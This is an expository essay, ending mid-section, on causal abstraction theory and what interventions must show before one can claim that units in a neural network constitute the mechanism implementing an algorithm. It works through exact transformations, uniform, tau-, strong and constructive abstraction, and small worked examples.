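# Exact transformations, restricted intervention sets and measures of approximate causal abstraction error

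## Causal models of a network and what a constitution claim asserts

Causal abstraction is a theory of how causal models at different levels of detail relate to one another. According to the theory, a simpler model correctly describes a more detailed one when interventions on the two models have matching effects. Researchers in many sciences can describe the same system at more than one level. They can study human behaviour through neurons or through beliefs and desires, and an election through single voters or through blocs of voters. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask what it would mean for the coarser account to be faithful to the finer one.

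Much recent work applies the theory to neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how these networks produce their outputs. They often propose that a network carries out some short algorithm, and many also claim that certain groups of units, with their activity, make up the mechanism by which the network performs the task. This constitution claim is stronger than the claim that the units affect the output or correlate with it. We need a definition of a causal model to see what evidence could support a constitution claim.

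### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model has variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and equations that specify how the variables depend on one another. Exogenous variables represent factors determined outside the model and have no equations. A setting of all of them is called a context. The remaining variables are endogenous, and each has one equation. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, a context determines the value of every variable, because we can solve the equations one at a time in order of dependence.

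*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives as an example a small logic circuit with four binary inputs, X1 to X4. The variable E1 is 1 if X1 and X2 are equal and 0 otherwise, E2 does the same for X3 and X4, and the output Z is 1 if E1 and E2 are equal and 0 otherwise. Z is therefore 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use the same task to study relational reasoning. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so E1 = 1, E2 = 0 and Z = 0.

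A hard intervention X ← x produces a new model by replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving every other variable's function unchanged. Applying E2 ← 1 to the circuit while it runs on 0, 0, 0, 1 removes the link from X3 and X4 to E2, keeps the function for Z, and changes Z from 0 to 1. Setting a variable is different from observing its value. Someone who observes that E2 is 1 in an undisturbed run may conclude that X3 and X4 are equal. That conclusion doesn't follow after the intervention, because E2 would be 1 whatever the inputs were.

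Beckers and Halpern add a set of allowed interventions to the definition. These are the interventions the modeller cares about, for instance because they are within human control. Two models need to agree only on the interventions in this set, so how much their agreement shows depends heavily on the set's size.

### The network as a low-level model

A feed-forward neural network fits the definition without idealisation. Each unit is a variable whose value, its activation, is a real number. The unit's equation applies a fixed function, such as ReLU(n) = max(0, n), to a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. The network's input serves as the context. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that the nodes of the network's graph can be single neurons or larger components such as attention heads, which move information between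 positions in a text. Either way, the equations are recorded in the network's weights.

Researchers have more access to a neural network than to most other systems they study causally. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with the weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate every low-level variable in a network with perfect precision. An interpretability researcher can overwrite one number and rerun the program, whereas a neuroscientist who silences a cell with a drug has to worry about the drug's other effects. In a sense, then, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, but people lack a description they can understand. They can't get one from behaviour alone, because very different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that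 does as well as a child on tests of reasoning about other minds, perhaps by interpolating between patterns in its training text.

Proposing an algorithm as a high-level model of a network therefore requires writing the algorithm as a causal model and specifying which states of the network count as which states of the algorithm. The function that specifies this is called the state map, usually written τ. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election. Their low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that may or may not run, and a total vote. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33, and replaces the overall total with a variable for who won. Here τ adds up the votes in each group and checks for a majority, discarding how individuals within each group voted. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed.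 Beckers and Halpern call this restriction critical because it is unclear what forcing voter 3 to vote yes would correspond to among the group totals.

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build by hand a network of thirteen units that implements the circuit. The first hidden layer has four units, which compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). If x1 and x2 are equal, the first two units are both 0; if not, exactly one of them is positive. So τ can assign E1 the value 1 when these two activations are equal and 0 when they differ, and it can assign E2 in the same way from the other two units. It assigns Z the value 1 when the output unit is not above zero. Four further hidden units correspond to nothing in the circuit. The circuit correctly describes the network in the sense the theory requires, because intervening on the network and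 then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then intervening on the circuit.

Trained networks rarely have such a simple structure. When researchers trained a network on this same task, they could not find groups of individual units that corresponded to E1 and E2. They had to rotate the activation space first, so that the variables were represented by directions across many units.

### What a constitution claim asserts

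The notion of mechanism used here comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain some phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research seeks explanations of this kind. They add that mechanisms nest. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. No single level is uniquely mechanistic, so an account of a network as a short algorithm does not compete with an account in terms of its weights.

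The stock example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Biologists know which neurons and muscles bring this about. Craver, Glennan and Povich use the example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* to ask what makes one part of the worm, such as the touch-sensitive neuron ALML, a component of the mechanism for backing up when so many other parts are not. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, distinguishes constitution, which relates a whole mechanism to its phenomenon, from constitutive relevance, which relates a single component to that phenomenon. Interpretability papers make both kinds of claim, about a whole circuit or about one unit in it.

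Neither relation is causation. A cause and its effect do not overlap in space and time, and the effect depends on the cause but not the reverse. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) reconstructs Craver's original view as holding that a component and its phenomenon do overlap, and that each depends on the other. The tap on the head causes the worm's retreat, but the firing of ALML is part of the retreat and cannot cause it, because the firing would then have to cause itself. Craver and his co-authors borrow a comparison from the philosopher David Lewis, who noted that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

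Constitution also differs from correlation. Blood flow in the brain reliably rises when a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the performance. Craver concludes that the change in blood flow is not a component of the mechanism.

That verdict applies the account Craver gave in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which goes by the name of mutual manipulability. To establish that a part X, through its activity, is a component of the mechanism for what a system S does, it is enough to show that:

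1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes what S does;
3. some change to what S does changes X's activity.

The second condition corresponds to bottom-up experiments, in which one either removes ALML and checks whether the worm still retreats from a tap, or injects current into ALML and checks whether the worm retreats without a tap. The third corresponds to top-down experiments, in which one taps the worm and records from ALML. Craver and his co-authors insist that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may change nothing even though both are components. Critics object that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts, but the three conditions are a fair starting point as a summary of how experimenters actually argue.

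### The two-copy network

A very small network illustrates the scope of these conditions. It has three binary inputs, A, B and C, and two hidden units, H1 and H2, that both compute A AND B. The output Y equals H1 when C = 0 and 1 − H2 when C = 1. Ordinary ReLU units can implement this network, with H1 and H2 each computing ReLU(A + B − 1) and Y computing ReLU(H1 − C) + ReLU(C − H2).

The algorithm proposed as its high-level model has one intermediate variable, S = A AND B, and the output Y = S XOR C. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when its arguments differ. The state map leaves the inputs and the output unchanged. It assigns S the value 0 when both hidden units are 0, and 1 when both are 1.

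| A | B | C | H1 | H2 | Y in the network | S | Y in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Network and algorithm give the same output on all eight inputs, and the hidden units always have the values that the state map requires.

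Both hidden units also satisfy mutual manipulability. With inputs written in the order A, B, C, setting H1 to 1 on (0, 0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, and switching the input from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0) changes both H1 and the output from 0 to 1. H2 has no effect on the output when C = 0, but it meets the criterion when C = 1. Setting it to 1 on (0, 0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching the input from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1) changes both H2 and the output. So H1 and H2 are components of whatever mechanism computes Y, though what they compute within it is still open.

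Consider a rival algorithm with the intermediate variable T = B XOR C, where Y equals T when A = 1 and C when A = 0. It also gives the right output on all eight inputs. Suppose its defender claims that the hidden pair H1, H2 carries T. The experiments just described are not evidence against this claim, because the three conditions still hold: the units are parts of the network, changing them changes the output, and changing the input changes them. But the rival also predicts that changing T cannot affect Y when A = 0, which the three conditions do not test. If the network is run on (0, 0, 0) with both hidden units set to 1, the rival predicts an output of 0, whichever value of T this setting represents, but the network outputs 1. The original algorithm correctly predicts this output, since S = 1 and C = 0 give 1 XOR 0 = 1.

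Causal abstraction therefore requires more than mutual manipulability does. When a part is set to a particular value in a particular context, the effect on the whole must be the one that a stated algorithm predicts. It is not enough that some change to the part makes some difference to the whole. Craver and colleagues have since moved some way in this direction with a matching requirement. The activity experimenters produce in a part must be of the same kind as the activity they record there while the phenomenon occurs, and the two must overlap in range. (Overstimulating the worm's neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head does not, so the cell's death is no evidence about retreating.) Each hidden unit of the two-copy network meets this requirement, because 0 and 1 are values it takes anyway. But the requirement still does not refer to an algorithm, and it would not have exposed the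 rival.

One successful prediction does not establish the original algorithm either. Researchers could also set the hidden pair to other values and in other contexts. Setting H1 while leaving H2 alone can put the network into a state that is not in the table and to which the state map assigns no value of S. Interchange interventions, which are common in experiments on real networks, set internal values only to those they take on some other input. Even on the interventions that researchers do try, a trained network may not agree perfectly with the algorithm. Which interventions must a network and an algorithm agree on, and how closely, before their agreement supports the claim that certain units constitute the mechanism?

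## Exact transformations between causal models

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the first general definition of agreement between two causal models of one system. They wanted a single test for several kinds of simplification, such as leaving variables out, replacing many variables with their average, or replacing a process that unfolds over time with a model of the state it settles into. For example, a litre of gas contains about 10^22 molecules, and someone who reasons about its temperature and pressure instead needs to know that heating the gas has the same effect in both descriptions. Rubenstein and colleagues call the relation between two models an exact transformation when the models agree perfectly on every allowed intervention.

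### The definition

In their version, a causal model also has a probability distribution over contexts. The equations may be cyclic, as long as they have exactly one solution, with probability one, under every allowed intervention. Because the context is random, the other variables are random too, and each allowed intervention produces a probability distribution over the model's states.

Their example is a room with a window and two light bulbs. Each bulb is lit with probability 1/2, daylight comes through the window with probability 1/2, and the room is light if at least one of these sources is on. People can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch or cover the window, so the allowed interventions are removing the first bulb, removing the second, removing both, and the empty intervention, which changes nothing. If the three sources are independent, the room is light with probability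 7/8 with both bulbs in place, 3/4 with one, and 1/2 with neither.

These interventions have a natural order. One comes before another if the later one sets all the same variables to the same values, and possibly sets others. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, since a person can remove the first and then the second without undoing anything. The order is only partial, because removing just the first bulb comes neither before nor after removing just the second.

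To compare two models, we need the state map τ and a second function, the intervention map ω. The state map also turns a distribution over low-level states into a distribution over high-level ones: the probability of a high-level state is the total probability of all the low-level states that τ sends to it. The intervention map assigns an allowed high-level intervention to each allowed low-level one. Write L(i) for the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and H(j) for the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if there is an intervention map such that, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

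τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)).

The intervention map ω must also be surjective, so every allowed high-level intervention is the image of at least one low-level intervention. It must preserve order as well, so if i comes before j, then ω(i) either comes before ω(j) or equals it.

Beckers and Halpern describe the equation as two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level distribution. The first is to intervene on the low-level model and then apply τ to the resulting distribution. The second is to translate the intervention with ω and apply the translated intervention to the high-level model. The maps commute if both ways give the same distribution.

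Suppose we describe the room with only two variables, the number N of lit bulbs and whether the room is light. Removing both bulbs then corresponds to N ← 0, and in both models the room is light with probability 1/2. Removing only the first bulb has no counterpart, because it leaves N at 0 or 1 with equal probability, whereas a hard intervention on N would fix it at one value. The empty intervention doesn't match either, because N is sometimes 2 in the undisturbed room. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that if a low-level intervention leaves no high-level variable constant, no hard intervention on the high-level model can reproduce its effect. So the description in terms of N is an exact transformation if people may only remove both bulbs or none, but not if they may also remove a single bulb.

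### What the conditions on the intervention map secure

If people can physically carry out every allowed low-level intervention, surjectivity guarantees that they can carry out every allowed high-level one in at least one way. Adding N ← 2 to the allowed high-level interventions for the room would break surjectivity, because nobody can switch the bulbs on and so no low-level intervention would realise it.

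Rubenstein and colleagues regard order preservation as one of the core ideas of their paper, and they construct two cases to show what happens without it. In both, the low-level model has variables X1, X2 and X3, where X3 equals X1 + X2 plus noise. The high-level model keeps only the sum X1 + X2 and X3.

In one case, X2 always equals −X1 without intervention, so the sum is always 0. Setting X2 to 0 lets the sum vary with X1. An intervention map could therefore send the empty intervention to "sum ← 0" and X2 ← 0 to the empty intervention, and all the distributions would match. The high-level model would then represent a system without interventions as one with an intervention. Order preservation excludes this map. The empty intervention comes before every other, so it must map to one that comes before every other allowed high-level intervention, and only the empty intervention does.

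In the other case X1 is always 1 and X2 varies. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both variables to 0 makes the sum 0. The map that sends these interventions to "sum ← 1" and "sum ← 0", and the empty intervention to itself, again matches every distribution. But at the low level one can set X2 to 0 and then also set X1 to 0. At the high level the second step would have to undo the first, because the sum can't be fixed at both 1 and 0.

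When the map preserves order, this kind of conflict cannot arise. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem they call causal consistency. Suppose i comes before j, and someone performs i on the undisturbed low-level model and then adds whatever else j requires. Before i, after i and after j, applying τ to the low-level distribution gives exactly the corresponding high-level distribution, and the high-level interventions also build on one another without conflict. They conclude that we may then treat the high-level variables as causes, and not just as functions of the "truly" causal variables underneath. Without such a relation, in their view, a sentence like "raising temperature increases pressure" has no clear meaning.

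Order between low-level interventions must imply order between their high-level images, but the converse is not required. If it were, two different low-level interventions could never have the same image, because each would have to come before the other. This would exclude averaging, where many settings of the parts have the same mean.

Exact transformations are also transitive. If a second model is an exact transformation of a first, and a third is an exact transformation of the second, then the third is an exact transformation of the first. This holds because the composition of the two intervention maps is still surjective and order-preserving, and composing the two state maps preserves the equality of distributions. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in stages, say from units to groups of units and then from groups to an algorithm, and the overall transformation will still be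 exact. Both stages must use the same set of allowed interventions for the middle model.

### When an average can stand in for its parts

Scientists often summarise many variables by their average, and Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about when they may. The low-level model has n variables X and m variables Y, and each Y is a weighted sum of the X's plus noise. Arrange the weights in a matrix with one row for each Y and one column for each X. If every column adds up to the same number a, the two averages form an exact transformation, in which mean Y equals an/m times mean X plus averaged noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give the correct an/m when they restate the result.)

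Take two X's and two Y's, without noise:

- Y1 = X1 + 2·X2
- Y2 = 3·X1 + 2·X2

The column for X1 adds up to 1 + 3 = 4 and the column for X2 to 2 + 2 = 4, so Y1 + Y2 = 4·X1 + 4·X2, and mean Y is 4 times mean X. For example, setting the X's to (2, 0) gives Y's of 2 and 6, while setting them to (0, 2) gives 4 and 4. In both cases mean X is 1 and mean Y is 4. An extra unit of either X1 or X2 adds 4 to the total of the Y's, so mean X is enough to determine mean Y.

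Now let Y1 and Y2 both equal X1 + 2·X2. The columns add up to 2 and 4. The settings (2, 0) and (0, 2) still have the same mean X, but the first gives a mean Y of 2 and the second a mean Y of 4, so no equation can compute mean Y from mean X alone.

The intervention map cannot make the averages work by sending X ← (2, 0) to a joint intervention that sets mean X to 1 and mean Y to 2, because the map must preserve order. The intervention X ← (2, 0) comes before the larger intervention that also sets both Y's to 5. The image of that larger intervention must leave mean Y at 5, so it cannot include setting mean Y to 2, as order preservation would require.

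Even the successful example depends on restricting interventions to setting all the X's, all the Y's, all of both, or nothing. Suppose X1 and X2 vary independently with the same variance, and we set X1 to 2 but leave X2 alone. Mean X still varies because X2 does, so no hard intervention on mean X has this effect. The empty intervention doesn't have it either, because the variance of mean X has fallen by half. We therefore can't infer from an exact transformation built on averages what happens when one of the averaged variables is set by itself. For example, a high-level variable that averaged the activations of a hundred units could pass every test that sets all hundred, and we still might not know what any one of them does.

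The same holds for the theorem on processes that settle to an equilibrium. The low-level model describes the variables at every moment, the high-level model describes only their equilibrium values, and the allowed interventions hold a variable at one value for all time. Rubenstein and colleagues remark that in each of their worked examples, the transformation would no longer be exact if the set of allowed interventions were larger.

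### Total cholesterol

Total blood cholesterol is a real example of a failed aggregate. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and ran trials that assigned people to diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Rubenstein and colleagues report a current consensus that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. Because raising total cholesterol has no single effect, a model with total cholesterol as the cause is not an exact transformation of the model with LDL and HDL.

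Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put stylised numbers on the case. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected heart disease score is 2·LDL − HDL. In the undisturbed population, people whose total is one unit higher have an expected score half a unit higher. A model with total cholesterol as the cause, fitted to this population, therefore predicts that raising the mean total by 1 will raise the mean score by 1/2. Yet a diet that raises mean LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and by the same formula a diet that raises mean HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. (These diets shift a variable's distribution and do not fix its value, but the two routes can be compared in the same way.)

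Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't help. A change that raises the mean score by 1 should then raise mean total cholesterol by 1/6, but raising mean LDL by 1/2 raises the score by 1 and the total by 1/2.

The total-cholesterol model is right for diets that raise LDL and HDL equally. Raising each by 1/2 raises the total by 1 and the score by 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, as predicted. If the modeller allows only these diets, the aggregate that failed before becomes exact. This restriction could be reasonable, for instance if every food that people could buy raised both kinds by the same amount, but it would be worthless if the modeller had tried all the diets and kept the ones that fitted. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action counts as a given intervention only when its outcome matches the model's prediction, then every model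 that fits the undisturbed data counts as correct, and no experiment can refute any of them. The modeller therefore needs a reason for the restriction other than that it makes the predictions match.

### Exactness with very few interventions

Beckers and Halpern show that an exact transformation can hold between unrelated models. Their construction works for any two deterministic models, such as the two-copy network and the election with 99 voters. Suppose the network always runs on the input (0, 0, 0), and the election always takes place in a context in which neither advertisement runs and everyone votes no. Allow only the empty intervention in each model, so that each model is in a single state with probability one. Let one state map send every state of the network to the state of the election in that context, and let another send every state of the election to the state of the network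 on (0, 0, 0). Both maps commute with the only allowed intervention, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition constrains the high-level model only on states that have positive probability under some allowed intervention. With few contexts or few interventions, almost all of the high-level model can be arbitrary.

As a first remedy, Beckers and Halpern define a transformation as uniform if, for every distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes it exact. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, interprets this and their later changes as a way to exclude incompatible models whose distributions were artificially chosen to agree. Beckers and Halpern state that the two unrelated models fail the uniform test, but the models pass under their own definition. The state map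 sends every state of the network to the same state of the election, so it does not matter how often the network receives each input. Their stricter notion of τ-abstraction does exclude the example, because it also requires the state map to reach every high-level state.

Varying the contexts also fails to separate rival algorithms that give incompatible accounts of what happens between input and output. Suppose the two-copy network runs on all eight inputs, with any probabilities, and interventions are allowed only on A, B and C. The algorithm with the intermediate variable S = A AND B is then an exact transformation of the network, and so is the rival with T = B XOR C. The rival qualifies because a state map in this definition may use the entire low-level state, so it can compute T from the inputs and ignore the hidden units. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that, in a model without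 circular dependence, leaving out variables that no allowed intervention sets always gives an exact transformation. A third model, which has no intermediate variable and computes Y directly as (A AND B) XOR C, is therefore exact as well.

We now allow two more interventions, which set both hidden units to 0 or both to 1, and assume that all eight inputs are equally likely. The algorithm with S remains exact, because these interventions correspond to S ← 0 and S ← 1. The other two models fail because the network outputs 1 − C when both hidden units are set to 1. None of A, B, C, T and Y is then constant, whereas a hard intervention on either model would hold at least one of its variables constant, so no hard intervention can reproduce this. Leaving the models without an intervention doesn't reproduce it either, because neither model always outputs 1 − C.

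If H1 ← 1 is allowed on its own, the algorithm with S fails too. On the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), this intervention leaves the hidden pair at (1, 0), so a state map that computes S from the pair must assign the same value of S both times. Since Y = S XOR C, the algorithm's outputs on the two inputs would have to differ, but the network outputs 1 on both. Fixing Y at 1 in the algorithm does not help, because the network still outputs 0 on (1, 1, 1) under the same intervention.

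In the room with two bulbs, the allowed set of interventions depended on what people could reach. Researchers face no such limit with a neural network, and it is clear which action carries out which intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues treat networks as an exception because in most sciences it is unclear which actions count as interventions on even the low-level variables. Researchers therefore choose the allowed set for a network themselves, and calling an algorithm an exact transformation of the network means little until they have stated that set. The intervention map ω is almost as free, because Rubenstein and colleagues' definition does not require it to follow from τ.

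## Stricter definitions that tie interventions to the state map

The definition of an exact transformation lets a modeller choose the state map and the intervention map almost independently. Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom through a sequence of stricter definitions. They motivate these with pairs of models that satisfy a weaker definition even though neither model sensibly describes the other.

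### Uniform transformations

Two models can give the same probabilities even though their mechanisms differ. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give the example of an alarm that responds to earthquakes and smoke, each of which occurs with probability 1/2. The alarm rings if at least one of them occurs, except that a fair coin decides whether to reverse its response. The high-level model merges earthquake and smoke into one variable, disaster. Because of the coin, the alarm rings half the time whether or not there is a disaster. A high-level model in which disasters have no effect on the alarm is therefore an exact transformation of the detailed model, even if we allow interventions that set both earthquake and smoke to any values. A model in which disasters do affect the alarm is an exact transformation too.

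A uniform transformation, by contrast, must be exact for every distribution over low-level contexts. Suppose the coin never reverses the response. The alarm then rings when we set earthquake to 1 and stays silent when we set both earthquake and smoke to 0. In the model without the link, the alarm behaves the same way under both interventions, so that model fails this requirement.

Beckers and Halpern prove that uniformity amounts to a condition without probabilities, provided that the allowed interventions are countable. There must be a context map τ_U, from low-level contexts to high-level contexts, such that for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i,

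τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Here M_L(u, i) is the state of the low-level model in context u after intervention i, and M_H gives the same for the high-level model. The proof puts all the probability on a single low-level context. Each intervention then leaves the low-level model in one definite state, and the high-level contexts that don't produce the image of that state have probability zero. The union of countably many such sets of contexts also has probability zero, so some high-level context works for all the interventions at once. For a neural network, this means the algorithm must match the network on each input separately, and the same high-level context must work for every intervention on that input.

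### The derived intervention map and τ-abstraction

Uniform transformations can still relate models that clearly differ. For example, suppose two models have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In the copying model, X2 always equals X1, and in the independent model, each variable has its own exogenous cause. The copying model allows only the interventions X1 ← 0 and X1 ← 1, and the independent model allows only setting both variables to 0 or both to 1. The state map leaves every state unchanged, and the intervention map pairs X1 ← 0 with setting both variables to 0, and X1 ← 1 with setting both to 1. Paired interventions always produce the same state, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the copying model has a causal link between X1 and X2. Beckers and Halpern attribute this to the intervention map, because if the state map changes nothing, X1 ← 0 should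 map to itself.

Their other counterexample has a high-level model that is more detailed than the low-level one. It adds to any model a switch that influences every variable. The original equations hold when the switch is 1, and arbitrary equations hold when it is 0. The state map sends each state of the original model to the same state with the switch at 1. The enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original because we can always choose high-level contexts in which the switch is 1. An algorithm proposed for a network could therefore include a switch that scrambles all its outputs and still count as a uniform transformation of the network, even though no network state corresponds to the scrambled setting.

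Beckers and Halpern exclude this case by requiring the state map to be surjective, so that every high-level state is the image of some low-level state. Xia and Bareinboim remark that surjectivity adds no mathematical benefit and is there because people expect an abstraction to be less complex. But in the switch example, it excludes a model that would otherwise pass. Zennaro points out that some definitions deliberately allow high-level variables that nothing in the low-level model explains, such as a factor that is exogenous at the low level but an ordinary variable at the high level.

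To prevent mismatches like the one between the copying and independent models, Beckers and Halpern calculate the intervention map from the state map. For a given low-level intervention, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect every low-level state in which the variables being set have their new values. The other variables may have any values at all, including combinations that never occur when the model runs.
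2. Apply the state map to each of these states.
3. Check whether the resulting set contains exactly the high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention. If it does, that intervention is the image. If it doesn't, the low-level intervention has no counterpart, and the modeller leaves it out.

At most one high-level intervention can match a given low-level intervention. The calculation that finds it uses the state map and the variables' possible values but none of the equations, so nobody can adjust the result to make a prediction correct.

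In the election with 99 voters, forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the total for that voter's group anywhere from 1 to 33. This intervention has no counterpart, because a hard intervention on the total would fix it at one number, and without an intervention it could be anywhere from 0 to 33. Setting all 33 votes in a group does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total. The state map now determines which interventions to allow, which had seemed to be a matter of judgement.

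A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level one if the state map is surjective, some surjective context map satisfies the equation above with the derived intervention map, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images of the allowed low-level ones. The copying and independent models fail this test under the identity map because X1 ← 0 now corresponds to itself, and it determines X2 in one model but has no effect on it in the other.

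### Strong abstraction and the two-copy network

With a τ-abstraction, the modeller can still choose which low-level interventions to allow. Strong abstraction removes this choice too, by allowing every low-level intervention that has a counterpart under the derived map. It also requires these counterparts to include every possible high-level intervention.

To apply this to the two-copy network, we need a state map that gives S a value in every state. The map used so far gives none when H1 and H2 differ. Suppose the map instead sets S to the value of H1 and ignores H2. The low-level states compatible with H1 ← 1 then map to all the high-level states with S = 1 and no others, so H1 ← 1 maps to S ← 1. The low-level states compatible with H2 ← 1 include every combination of A, B, C, H1 and Y. They therefore map to all the high-level states, so H2 ← 1 maps to the empty intervention.

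The algorithm therefore predicts that setting H2 to 1 changes nothing. But on the input (0, 0, 1), where S = 0 and C = 1, the network outputs 1 without an intervention and 0 when H2 is set to 1. No single high-level context can give both outputs without an intervention, so strong abstraction fails.

Other ways of reading S off the two units fare no better, if S must still be 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Setting H1 to 1 is enough to refute each of them:

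| S is read as | H1 ← 1 maps to | Input | Network outputs | Algorithm outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | S ← 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| H2 | empty intervention | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| H1 AND H2 | empty intervention | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| H1 OR H2 | S ← 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The problem with H2 is general. If the state map ignores a low-level variable, the derived map sends every intervention on that variable to the empty intervention. Strong abstraction therefore requires that interventions on ignored variables do not affect any high-level variable.

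This is stricter than Beckers and Halpern seem to have intended. They say that all three kinds of simplification in Rubenstein and colleagues' paper, including leaving variables out and averaging, satisfy their strictest definition, which includes strong abstraction. But if X affects M, M affects Y, and we leave M out, the simplified model can still be right about how X affects Y, while the derived map treats setting M as no intervention even though it changes Y.

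Averages of unbounded numbers have the same problem. If we set X1 to 2 and X2 can be any real number, their mean can still be any real number. The derived map therefore sends X1 ← 2 to the empty intervention, even though setting X1 to 2 usually changes the mean. Beckers and Halpern say that the derived map is defined only for interventions on all the averaged variables together. This is true for the votes in the election, which are 0 or 1, but not for unbounded quantities. The difference matters for neural networks, where a high-level variable may well be a weighted sum of real-valued activations.

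### Constructive abstraction

Several of Beckers and Halpern's examples are not strong abstractions because two high-level variables depend on the same low-level variables. In one, the low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level model has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, so are at least 2,500 in the left half, so we can't set the upper count to 5,000 and leave the left count unrestricted. Replacing the two counts with a single count for both halves together gives a strong abstraction.

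Constructive abstraction rules out such sharing. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables whose values alone determine its value. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few technical conditions.

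Xia and Bareinboim require that variables be grouped so that no causal path leaves a group and comes back to it. For example, a unit in a network's first layer and a unit in its third cannot form a group by themselves if the first-layer unit affects the third-layer unit through a unit in the second layer, because the group would then be both a cause and an effect of the second-layer unit. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) connects constructive abstractions to graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. In these graphs, one group has an arrow to another if any of its members directly affects a member of the other, and cycles are not allowed.

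Later authors use "strong" and "constructive" in different senses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the definitions to networks, keeps the requirement that the models agree on every low-level intervention with a high-level counterpart. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes strength only as consistency for all high-level interventions. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define constructive abstraction by interventions on whole groups of variables, so their definition places no condition on interventions that set an unmapped variable.

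A third algorithm for the two-copy network is a constructive abstraction by Lorenz and Tull's definition but not by Beckers and Halpern's. Let S = A AND B as before, but let Y equal S when C = 0 and 1 − (A AND B) when C = 1. Suppose we read S off H1 and leave H2 unmapped. Setting H1 in the network then has the same effect on the output as setting S in the algorithm. Both determine the output when C = 0 and do nothing when C = 1. The algorithm fails Beckers and Halpern's definition because setting H2 changes the output when C = 1.

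For a constitution claim, the looser definition is too permissive in one respect, because an algorithm can satisfy it even when the state map ignores H2, which determines the output for half of all inputs and meets the criterion of mutual manipulability. A researcher who inferred from the abstraction that H1 is the whole mechanism would be wrong. But Beckers and Halpern's definition rejects any algorithm that skips an intermediate step that the network's computation passes through, and a short description of a deep network has to skip many of them.

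Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each equation of the high-level model must correspond to an identifiable piece of the low-level model. This is closer to what is needed to support a claim about component parts, though Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

### When it is reasonable to leave interventions out

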